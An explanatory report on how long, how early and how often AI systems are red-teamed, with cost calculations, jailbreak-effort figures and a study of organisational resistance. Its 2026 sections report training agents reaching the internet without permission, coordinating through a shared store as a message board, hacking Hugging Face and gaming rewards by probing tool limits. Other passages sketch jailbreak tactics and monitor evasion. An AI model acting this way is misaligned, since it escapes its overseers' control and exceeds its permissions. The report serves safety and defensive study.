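| Design | The purpose, the planned data, likely misuse | Any actual answer | Domain experts, future users, security engineers | Whether to build the system, and with what data |
| Base model | Knowledge and abilities without safeguards | Refusals, filters, tools | Domain experts, machine-learning researchers | Which safeguards to build |
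| Post-training | Refusals, habits that training rewards, the barriers around the model | Behaviour inside a product | Skilled attackers, machine-learning researchers, security engineers | Training data and rewards, whether the run continues |
| Internal use | Long, real tasks with staff's access | Strangers' requests, unfamiliar languages | Staff who know the internal systems, monitoring specialists | Who may use the model, and its permissions |
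| Integrated product | Model, filters, tools and data together | How large numbers of people will use it | Security engineers, domain experts, native speakers | Filters, permissions, interface |
| Pre-release | The version that will ship | Very rare failures, slow changes in users' habits | Outside testers, people like the future users | Release date, who gets access, warnings |
| After release | Real use | Harm nobody reports | Investigators, domain experts, monitoring specialists | Updates, restrictions, withdrawal |

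A developer doesn't need a separate team for each row. NVIDIA divides the work by type of weakness. Security specialists look for technical flaws, responsible-AI staff look for harm and abuse, and machine-learning researchers look for weaknesses in the model itself. The company prefers to keep them on the same or neighbouring teams because they learn from one another.

### Before there is a model

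Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming should start at inception, because decisions people make long before anyone writes code can cause an AI system to fail. They propose continuing it through six more stages: design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

At inception, the red team questions whether the problem needs AI and imagines how the system could work technically but fail commercially, ethically or socially. It also gets the people behind the project to say what the system must never do. A hospital might say that its chatbot must never give a dose without asking the patient's age. Engineers can build in that rule if they hear it early enough. During design, the team looks for components that might interact badly and for ways users might rely on the system too much. It checks that the plans include monitoring and a way to intervene.

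Timing could matter when red-teaming data because problems may be easier to fix before training. The team asks which patients are missing from the records, whether someone could have planted false records, and whether supposedly anonymous records could identify people. NVIDIA suggests discussing a scenario in which a customer asks about personal information in a dataset that a company has already used to train several models. The company could have deleted the records before training, but now it might have to retrain the models.

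During development, engineers add other people's code and connections to other systems, either of which an attacker might use. At deployment, the team asks what happens when an update fails or traffic surges. During maintenance, the team deals with the system's slow decline as its training data goes out of date. At retirement, old conversations may survive in backups, and a hospital that switches chatbots may lose what its staff had learned about recognising the old one's mistakes.

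This argument rests on systems theory and computer security. Majumdar and colleagues report no project that went through all seven stages, so nobody can say how many failures the early stages would have prevented. They acknowledge that coordination would be hard and that security methods may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically. Tools for tracking problems across components still need to be built.

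A design-stage red team predicts failures, and a company that acted on every prediction could cripple a product to prevent failures that would never have happened. Majumdar and colleagues partly accept this, since they say organisations needn't address every risk a red team identifies. Their case is most convincing for the decision whether to build the system, which gets more expensive to reverse at every later stage.

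### GPT-4, from early versions to Bing Chat

Once a model exists, testers can find failures instead of predicting them. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. In an account published by the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI says the 41 experts used early versions of GPT-4 and later ones with safeguards still under development. The company listed the areas it thought were riskiest, tested them, adjusted the list, and then ran more rounds as it added safeguards.

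The experts' findings prompted safety research and further tests. OpenAI says that it reduced the risk in many of the areas the experts identified, through technical measures, usage policies and enforcement, and that some risks remained. An expert who saw only the final version could have influenced the policies but would have had little chance to influence the research. OpenAI had no comparison group, such as a similar model that experts tested only in its last month, so its account can't show what the extra time achieved.

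OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o. According to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, used snapshots of the model from different stages of training and safety work over several months. By repeating an attack on successive snapshots, a tester can learn which failures disappear without a specific repair, and the number of such failures helps determine whether early testing is worthwhile.

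Microsoft also tested GPT-4 for Bing Chat, its first product built on the model. After learning of GPT-4 in October 2022, the company asked its first group of more than 20 specialists to find as many risks as they could in the raw model. It also gave a few national-security specialists access and interviewed them about risks in their field. The results helped Microsoft decide what to investigate further and which early protections to build.

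As Bing Chat matured, more than 50 specialists from across Microsoft tested the application with its protections in place. Each week they probed the highest-priority features and risks, recorded the results and worked with the colleagues measuring and reducing those risks. The first group's list of risks helped them focus, but they still found new risks, and Microsoft changed its priorities to investigate them. Examples from the weekly rounds also became starting points for larger test sets.

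Some failures can't appear until a product exists, because a raw model has no search results to misquote and no filter for an attacker to bypass. The configuration flaws that UK AISI found at OpenAI were of this kind.

But Microsoft doesn't say what the new risks were or how many it found. The second team was more than twice as large as the first, worked in repeated rounds and knew what the first had found. Any of these advantages might have helped it find new risks in the raw model too. Microsoft reasonably concludes that developers need to test both the model and the applications built on it, but its experience offers little guidance on how to divide a fixed number of hours between them.

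### When an early round pays for itself

Suppose a red team tests an early version of the medical chatbot and finds 20 failures. Eight of them would have disappeared anyway as development continued, and connecting the chatbot to its filters and patient records will add six new ones. Repairing a failure takes an engineer, say, one day early in development and five days late in development.

If the company tests only the finished product, the team finds the 12 surviving failures and the six new ones, and the 18 repairs cost 90. If the company tests twice, it repairs 20 failures early for 20 and six late for 30, a total of 50, plus the cost of the early round. The early round saves money if it costs less than 40.

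If a late repair costs only 1.5, testing late costs 27 and testing twice costs 29, so the early round raises the total cost even if the exercise is free. When it tests twice, the company spends eight units fixing failures that would have gone away by themselves.

More generally, if each late repair costs c and the extra exercise costs X, the early round lowers the total cost when 12c is greater than 20 + X. If the exercise is free, late repairs have to cost more than about 1.67 times as much as early ones to justify testing early. If the exercise costs ten units, they have to cost more than 2.5 times as much. The six integration failures don't affect this result, because the company repairs them late either way. They are a reason to test the finished product even if the company tested an earlier version.

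The calculation treats all failures alike, but repair costs vary. If the chatbot uses a rude phrase, a late repair may take one line in a filter. If the training data include almost no children, the company may have to collect more data and train the model again. It would therefore make sense to use scarce early hours on problems that are expensive to repair late. A team that could recognise the eight temporary failures would also save money by leaving them alone.

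The calculation also assumes that late testers find every problem and that the company fixes them all. If launch is a week away and three dangerous answers get through, the calculation leaves out the harm to patients.

Nobody seems to have measured the ratio of late to early repair costs for AI systems. OpenAI's account of GPT-4 and Microsoft's of Bing Chat give no repair costs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says that securing its research environments that summer brought "great cost and delays". It estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. But it doesn't estimate what the same protections would have cost if installed earlier.

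A developer could measure the ratio by recording when each failure was found and how many hours it took to repair. To learn how many failures disappear by themselves, it could leave a random half of the minor early ones unrepaired and test for them again in the finished product.

### Harm before release

So far, the trade-off has assumed that a failure does no harm until customers have the product. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this is a poor assumption for powerful models. Testing before release suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, in three ways:

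- Someone could steal the model and misuse it.
- An employee could misuse it.
- The model could pursue goals nobody intended, during training or while staff are using it.

METR adds that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from customers or stop its staff from using it, but a thief can take the model as long as it exists. METR therefore wants developers to forecast what a model will be able to do, avoid training one they can't handle safely, and at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. METR still considers testing before release necessary, because it can prevent many harms by outside users.

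Red-teaming helps more with some of the three risks than with others. To reduce theft, a red team would attack the company's security, and it would learn little from questioning the model. Misuse by employees depends largely on who has access and who is watching. Only the third risk requires testers to probe the model's own behaviour, and they have to do that during training or before staff get access.

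Developers' policies had become partly consistent with this argument. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies typically plan to evaluate models during training, before release and after release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, and during development for one that reaches the next level, "Critical". But the risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models, and covers models it uses internally only in some cases.

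### What happened in 2026

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, the kind of event METR had warned about, happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that required testing only before release would not have covered that model.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared software store, asking for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet without permission, and by the end of the month an internal team had noticed both kinds of behaviour. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

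On 4 July the agents' activity put the software store out of service. Engineers rebuilt it and OpenAI restarted the evaluations, but the people leading the response didn't know that agents had been using the store as a message board. A week later the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

The earlier calculation assumed that a company repairs whatever an early test finds. OpenAI had about six weeks between its staff's first observation and the breach but did not use them. The company admits that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and it is setting clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop a run.

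None of the early warnings came from a red-team exercise, as far as OpenAI's account shows. The incident is strong evidence that dangerous behaviour can appear during training and testing, but weaker evidence that a red team would have caught it.

OpenAI's investigation suggests what a red team could have looked for. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't succeed tried riskier and riskier methods. A red team could give a partly trained model an impossible task and see whether it stops.

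A red team might also have noticed that training was making the problem worse. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and some earned rewards for solutions obtained this way. A developer that discovers this during training can change the rewards, but one that discovers it afterward has to retrain the model or rely on filters and monitoring to contain the behavior.

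After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, which the July evaluations had lacked. Suppose the true rates are 20% in internal tests and 0.2% in the product. A red team that ran the product 100 times would have about an 82% chance of seeing no attempts. That result would be fairly good news for customers, but it would mislead the company about the danger to its own research systems.

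OpenAI made this comparison itself, on one kind of task, so the size of the drop may not apply elsewhere. It still shows a weakness in the usual argument for late testing. Testing the finished product resembles how customers use it, but the company starts using the model earlier, possibly with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reports. In July, Axios had already concluded in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during pre-release testing itself.

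### Red-teaming during training

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and red-team its research environments, and it began to require stronger evidence throughout training that models behave as intended.

On 20 September a model in training got around a network restriction and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the incident to 2 September but also says training resumed on 1 October, which fits an 11-day halt only if the incident happened on 20 September.

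During the halt, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines recommend that developers use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, to attack the barriers meant to contain the model. They also recommend red-teaming every service the model could reach during training.

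The guidelines also promote safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, an idea familiar from aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI presented safety cases for frontier training as "an aspirational north star" rather than a firm condition for continuing a run. By November it was treating them as part of its process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

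Reviews at these points let red-team findings influence training while it can still change. They also call for different expertise. Testing whether a model can escape from an isolated computer takes security engineers rather than doctors. OpenAI now also has teams of its strongest models try to access the internet, escape their boundaries and contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach.

An exercise like this can cause the harm it is meant to prevent, because a capable checkpoint might really escape. That is probably why the September guidelines call for a safety analysis before anyone uses a checkpoint in this way. Early testing can therefore be risky, in addition to taking staff time.

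The reviews' effect on decisions will matter more than their number. OpenAI says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, though red-teaming may have been only part of the reason.

### Internal use

A model usually gets more freedom when it leaves the research environment. IT之家 reports that OpenAI employees can then give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and other internal systems. At this stage the company can still limit the model's permissions, restrict who uses it or send it back for more training without disrupting customers.

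Internal use can also expose failures that short tests miss, because agents work on real tasks for a long time. In 2026 OpenAI described a model that had taken unwanted actions during long sessions with the company's staff. OpenAI replayed a small set of these cases with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

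OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. When it trained a model to remember them better, the model stayed within its instructions for longer. A tester who sends one request at a time would have been unlikely to notice the problem.

Outsiders have begun to test at this stage too, some of them as embedded assessors. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at four developers. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR did not claim that they had done so. Testing only released models would have been a poor basis for this conclusion, because the agents' opportunities depended on their access inside each company.

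Staff are a poor substitute for the public, though. A developer's employees know how the system works and what it is bad at. They are unlikely to ask it in Vietnamese about a toddler's fever, as a parent might.

### What only release reveals

Pre-release testers examine the version that will be released, but they see only a small fraction of the conversations users will have with it. If the medical chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, a team that holds 1,000 would almost certainly miss it, but a million conversations with patients would produce about ten cases.

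Users also do things that testers don't think of, such as asking for the kind of advice that red-teamers rarely requested in the comparison by Weidinger and colleagues. Majumdar and colleagues add that heavy traffic can cause failures that never appear in development, and that ordinary users often don't behave as developers assumed.

Other problems take time to appear. Patients who have had 50 good answers may stop checking doses with a pharmacist, which makes a later mistake more dangerous even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Medical advice can also change while the model stays the same. A pre-release team could predict either problem but could hardly observe it in a few weeks.

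Developers can gain some of this knowledge before release. Business Standard summarises a paper on the gaps in current safety tests that Anthropic published in November 2026. In one example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals the user's intention. Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, so that a pre-release test can cover the whole conversation.

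Real incidents are another source of better early tests. OpenAI says that when its models improved on evaluations based on real incidents, they also behaved more safely in actual use. OpenAI is describing its own models and has not published figures, but the claim fits Microsoft's experience of building larger test sets from examples people found by hand.

Even after release, a company learns only about the harm that someone notices. Majumdar and colleagues warn that many organisations track basic technical measures but miss a gradual decline in quality, and that frequent false alarms can lead staff to overlook real ones. A patient who receives a plausible but wrong dose and recovers has no reason to complain. To find that failure, a doctor would have to read a sample of ordinary conversations, including those in which the user thanked the system at the end.

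## How long should red-teaming last, and how often should it be repeated?

The launch date usually determines when pre-release testing stops, and testing after release has no natural end. In both cases, someone has to decide how much testing is enough and when results are too old to rely on. The evidence on duration comes from press reports, developers' own tests and one government institute. Advice on how often to repeat red-teaming is based more on argument than on measurement.

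### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests of new models. Eight people, some staff and some outside testers, said they had "just days" for work that would normally take months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 and found concerning capabilities only after two months. For o3, which OpenAI was about to release, they had less than a week.

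The complaints also concerned which models were tested. OpenAI had committed to running tests for misuse such as developing biological weapons. These tests require custom data, extra training of the model and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the company had run them only on older, less capable models. Some testers also worked on checkpoints instead of the final version, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

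OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Neither side gave figures on what the shorter tests missed. Some reduction in testing time is reasonable, because new models resemble old ones and testers can reuse earlier attacks. But a tester with one week would have to search about nine times as fast to find a problem that took two months to find in GPT-4.

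Calendar time is a crude measure of effort. Anthropic's biosecurity specialists also took six months, but their 150 hours were only about four weeks of full-time work for one person. Ten people could put in the same hours in two days, but they would have little chance to read up on a strange answer or build a tool for a second attempt.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The number of hours an expert needs to break a system is easier to compare. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of two leading systems released six months apart. On the first system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked across requests for help with biological misuse. The second system required a new attack that took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system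 it had tested.

Seven hours is a large improvement, but it is still only one working day. The comparison covers only two systems and one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies (2025), who works at the institute, gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that quotes a number of hours therefore needs to say which harm it applies to.

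Results from 2026 don't suggest that the hours needed to find a jailbreak rise steadily with each new model. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, experts from the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request the company had supplied. The security vendor Penligent writes that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

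OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. A GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, so a thousand processors would need about 29 days. Nobody knows how to convert GPU hours into expert hours, and the two figures may apply to different versions of the safeguards.

Effort can also be expressed as money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. That is more informative than "no jailbreak found" because readers can judge whether a likely attacker would spend more. The UK institute, however, repeatedly succeeded in attacking pre-launch versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had since fixed the reported attacks, but the different results are a reason to ask who tested a system, and how, before relying on a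 clean result.

### What thousands of hours found at Anthropic

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on classifiers, separate AI systems that protect some of its models by reading requests and answers and blocking dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an offer to testers of up to $15,000 for a single method that would get a guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

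About 183 people actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and surveys that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports submitted answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the guarded prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to sell.

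In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic web post, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the event had lasted only five days, Anthropic could have reported that nobody had succeeded.

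Time may not be the only reason for the late successes, since Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day. Participants also had an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find that out by trying the instructions.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later designs in much the same way. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of eight questions.

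| Design | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Reported time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| Answers checked together with requests | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Cheap check first, costly check if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0 in the bounty programme | 33 hours on average for the high-risk ones |
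| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

A hundred hours is more than 12 working days, so a tester with one week would have missed the attack on the second design. Adding people doesn't fully make up for a short deadline. Thirty testers who each work one eight-hour day contribute 240 hours, but unless they share what they learn, none of them gets as far as one tester would in 30 hours.

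The production version had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, about 0.5 per 100,000 queries compared with 1.9 for the first design. But it also received fewer queries, and attackers found only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000. At the first design's rate, that many queries would produce about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is likely real, especially since attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, but one discovery is too few to measure it well.

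### Two aids for deciding when to stop

A team can't keep testing until it has found every failure, so it needs a way to judge what further testing would add. It can use the earlier calculation that n attempts without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n. After 300 such attempts, the rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that limit to ten in a million takes 300,000 attempts without a failure.

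The other aid helps a team that is still finding failures. The team sorts the failures into types, then divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of failures found. The result is roughly the chance that the next failure found will be of a new type. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

If the red team for the medical chatbot has 200 findings, and 40 types have turned up only once, the chance that the next finding is of a new type is 40/200, or 20%. This is because, if the 200 findings were shuffled, the last one would be new only if none of the other 199 were of the same type, and that is true of 40 of them.

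The estimated chance that the next finding is a new type can be used to calculate how long it will take to find one. If each finding takes three hours, a new type takes about 15 hours when the chance is 20% and about 150 hours when it has fallen to 2%. A hospital might pay for 150 more hours if the next type could be a fatal dose, but stop much earlier if it expects only clumsy wording.

The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts its findings. Sorting wrong doses by medicine produces many types seen once, while a single "wrong dose" category groups them into one large type. A team that changes its categories halfway through can make the estimate fall without learning anything new about the chatbot.

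The UK AI Security Institute has released optstop, a tool that applies a similar idea to automated evaluations. It keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves computing power on a fixed set of tasks, but an estimate can also be stable because the tests keep repeating the same kind of attack.

### When attackers adapt

The 3/n rule works best for failures that nobody is trying to cause. If a team samples real questions from parents about children's medicines, and a pharmacist finds no wrong dose in 3,000 of the chatbot's answers, the hospital learns something useful about the next 3,000. This is because parents don't study the chatbot's refusals to get a wrong dose out of it.

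Attackers learn from each refusal, so their attempts aren't independent, and the hundredth may have a much better chance of succeeding than the first. After one success, they can repeat the attack and share it. The success rate for attacks of that kind can then jump from almost zero to almost 100% without any change in the system.

Bounty testers, for example, sent the third design in the table 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. By the 3/n rule, fewer than about one query in 190,000 would produce one. But Cunningham and colleagues note that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The estimate might have been right for queries like those in the programme, but the experts sent different ones.

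For a determined attacker, it is better to measure red-teaming by the number of skilled people who each work for a realistic length of time than by the number of single attempts. If one such person has a 20% chance of breaking the system within 40 hours, there is about a 33% chance that five of them working separately will all fail. It takes 14 people, or 560 hours in total, to bring that chance below 5%. The result applies only to people with similar skills and tools.

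The second aid has a related weakness, because it measures only how often this team, using these methods, finds something new. Suppose the chatbot's red team has reached 400 findings, with only eight types seen exactly once. The estimate has fallen to 2%, and the manager would like to stop. But if all the testers are English-speaking security engineers, they may have run out of ideas, and a Vietnamese-speaking nurse could still find three new types on her first morning.

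The most successful reports in Anthropic's first bounty worked mainly by making a harmful question sound innocent and by drawing out very long answers that earned points from the grader. Sharma and colleagues say participants had also tried encodings and role-play, which were among the most successful strategies in the public event soon afterwards. The guarded systems and the questions had changed, so the comparison can't show that the first group overlooked anything. It does suggest that methods that succeed repeatedly in one exercise are a poor guide to what will succeed in the next.

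A low estimate is therefore a good reason to replace the testers before ending the work. If new testers with different knowledge spend several days on the chatbot and keep finding known types of problem, the manager has much better grounds for stopping. If most of their findings are new, the 2% estimate applied only to the old team.

### Cheap tests often, expert tests when they matter

Hiring 14 skilled attackers for a week after every small update is impractical. *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (Barrett et al., 2024) proposes combining cheap tests with expensive ones to check for dual-use capabilities, meaning knowledge or skills that could help with useful research but also with a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber attack.

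The cheap test in Barrett and colleagues' proposal is an open benchmark, a set of questions and answers that anyone can see. It must leave out security-sensitive details, which limits its accuracy. The expensive test is a private exercise in which experts can use those details. Barrett and colleagues recommend that researchers first run both tests on a range of models and check whether the scores rise together. If they do, developers can run the benchmark often during development and call in the experts when a model scores high.

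Screening checkpoints with a benchmark first could greatly reduce costs. Suppose a developer has 20 saved checkpoints, a benchmark run costs one unit and an expert exercise costs 50. Having experts test every checkpoint would cost 1,000 units. Running the benchmark on all 20 and having experts test only the three with the highest scores would cost 170.

The plan depends on the correlation, which Barrett and colleagues expected to be substantial. A model that does badly on public questions but knows the sensitive details would be missed. A developer could guard against this by occasionally sending the experts a low-scoring model. Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that developers could game the benchmark by putting its questions into the training data.

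The UK AI Security Institute reports that models first beat biologists with PhDs on its open-ended questions in early 2024, and exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60% by late 2025. If every new leading model passes the threshold, the cheap test no longer helps a developer choose which models experts should examine. The developer then needs harder questions, or has to assume that each new model requires an expert exercise.

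A capability score also can't replace testing safeguards by attacking them, though it can help a developer decide where strong safeguards are needed. The institute compared models' scores on a science benchmark with how well they resisted attacks in a competition, and found that more capable models were not reliably harder to break (R² = 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation).

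For safeguards, a collection of old attacks is the closest equivalent of a benchmark that takes little effort to run. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, a practice known as regression testing, and then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Old attacks can quickly show whether a known weakness has returned, but testers need new attacks to find other weaknesses.

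### Calendars, trigger points and continuous testing

The simplest way to repeat red-teaming is on a fixed schedule. A company that tests every quarter can book a doctor months ahead and compare one round with the next. But if a new weakness appears at a random moment between rounds, the next round will start about six weeks later on average, and up to three months later. The company also pays for a full exercise even when the system has hardly changed since the last one.

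A trigger point is an event, set in advance, that requires a new round of testing. It might be a higher score on a capability test, access to a new tool, or release to a new group of users. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses trigger points. Trigger points focus testing on what has changed, provided that someone chooses the right events and notices when they happen.

Several small updates can add up to a large change without triggering a retest. If a company retests only when an update raises a capability score by at least 10%, five updates that each raise it by 4% will never trigger a test, although together they raise it by about 22%. Comparing each version with the last fully tested one, instead of the one just before it, solves this problem. Also retesting by a set date can cover changes nobody thought to list as triggers.

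Continuous testing shortens the wait further. OpenAI said it would run automated red-teaming throughout GPT-5.6's deployment, and that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and retests. An automated attacker can run every night, which no doctor could, but it will keep missing the same problems unless someone updates it. People still have to read what it finds.

The three methods suit different kinds of work. For the medical chatbot, a sensible plan would be to rerun old attacks and standard dose questions after every update, call in security engineers and clinicians when the chatbot gains a new function, and bring in new testers once or twice a year regardless. The exact intervals would be guesswork because none of these sources compares two schedules on the same system. A company should therefore record how many serious failures each round finds and adjust the intervals accordingly.

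### What a change does to old results

A model update can fix old failures, bring them back or introduce new ones. Rerunning the old attacks checks for the first two. But if the developer used those attacks in training, the new model may have learned to recognise them without becoming safer in general. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their evaluations by using only conversations from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers.

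Updating the model can also make an unchanged filter less effective. The UK AI Security Institute points out that an attacker and a more capable model might communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. A company that upgrades its chatbot but keeps the old filter therefore can't rely on the filter's earlier test results.

Sometimes the software around the model is at fault. During Anthropic's first bounty, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (small pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. An engineer could introduce the same error in an update that nobody thought of as a safety change.

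Old capability results understate what a model can do once new tools are available. In late 2024, software that let models use tools and divide up their work raised the best success rate on a programming benchmark by almost 40%, according to the institute. In its own cyber tests, two weeks of improving the software around one model added nearly ten percentage points, with no change to the model itself. Giving an agent more time and computing power can also improve its results, so a test that stopped after an hour may be a poor measure of what an agent can do when it works all week.

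A newly published attack can overturn a clean red-teaming result even if the system has not changed. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer whose safeguards had held in January would have had to test them again.

Old failures usually stay useful longer than old passes. Testers can add a recorded attack to the regression tests, and an answer that was dangerous from one model would be dangerous from the next for the same reason. A pass applies only to one version, with particular tools, against the attacks known at the time. If the medical chatbot gains access to patients' records, the hospital can reuse its dose questions and the pharmacist's notes, but none of its old results show whether the chatbot will reveal one patient's record to another.

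## What limits skilled red teams inside organisations?

A red team can have the right experts, enough time and a sensible schedule, and still change nothing because its managers don't want to hear what it found. The evidence comes mainly from two interview studies, one in China and one centred on the United States, and from press reports about a model that OpenAI decided not to release in 2026. Interviews can explain how findings get lost, but they are a poor way to measure how often this happens.

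### Seventeen practitioners in China

Ren, Cheon and Li, researchers at Syracuse University, interviewed 17 practitioners in China for *Organization Matters*. They found the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. The researchers wanted to study harm to users, so they turned away two people who tested AI systems for textile factories, where the main risk was substandard cloth.

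They used the first two interviews to improve their questions. The other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Of those 15 participants, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for red-teaming contractors and two on government projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

Two researchers first separately labelled what people described in five to ten of the transcripts, then discussed their disagreements. The team ended up with 266 labels in 31 categories, organised using a model from media studies. From these it identified three organisational problems, which it calls resistance, "mediocracy" and inertia.

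This method can reveal patterns that nobody thought to ask about, but another team might have grouped the same interviews differently. Participants who recruited one another may also share opinions. Most participants were testers, so the study includes little from the managers they complained about.

### Late, outnumbered and junior

Eleven participants said red-teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before release. If the two groups don't overlap, they include all 15 people in the main interviews, so none of them described red-teaming that usually started earlier.

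By that point a serious finding can threaten the launch. One contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another said his project's leaders also wanted the blue team to win. Both worked for outside firms, which have clients to please, so internal red teams may feel this pressure differently. An engineer at a fashion company, who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up, described a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

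Of the 13 participants in Ren and colleagues' study with a recorded team size, ten worked in red teams of ten or fewer, but one team had 50 members, so the teams were less consistently small than the paper says. The imbalance with the blue team may matter more than size, because a junior red-teamer needs courage as well as skill to report a flaw in a senior engineer's design. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. In another, the whole red team consisted of four part-time interns.

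Managers also distributed the most unpleasant work unevenly. At one company, men who were uncomfortable testing for AI-generated pornography left or moved to other tasks, and managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to quit. This was unfair to the women, and it meant the company chose testers for their willingness to stay instead of their knowledge. Most companies in the study offered no formal psychological support.

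### How findings get lost

Red teams meet resistance when fixing a flaw would require the company to redesign the product. One of the contractors tested weather-prediction software and found that his team could get into the underlying system and pause the sensors linked to it. The flaw was in the architecture, and the blue team could not fix it. Leaders had liked the team's earlier work, which produced entertaining fake weather disasters, and had considered using it to promote the product on social media. Eventually they became furious and ordered the team to stop.

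An organisation may have good reasons to order its red team to stop attacking sensors, especially if people rely on them, but the order doesn't repair the flaw and wouldn't stop a real attacker.

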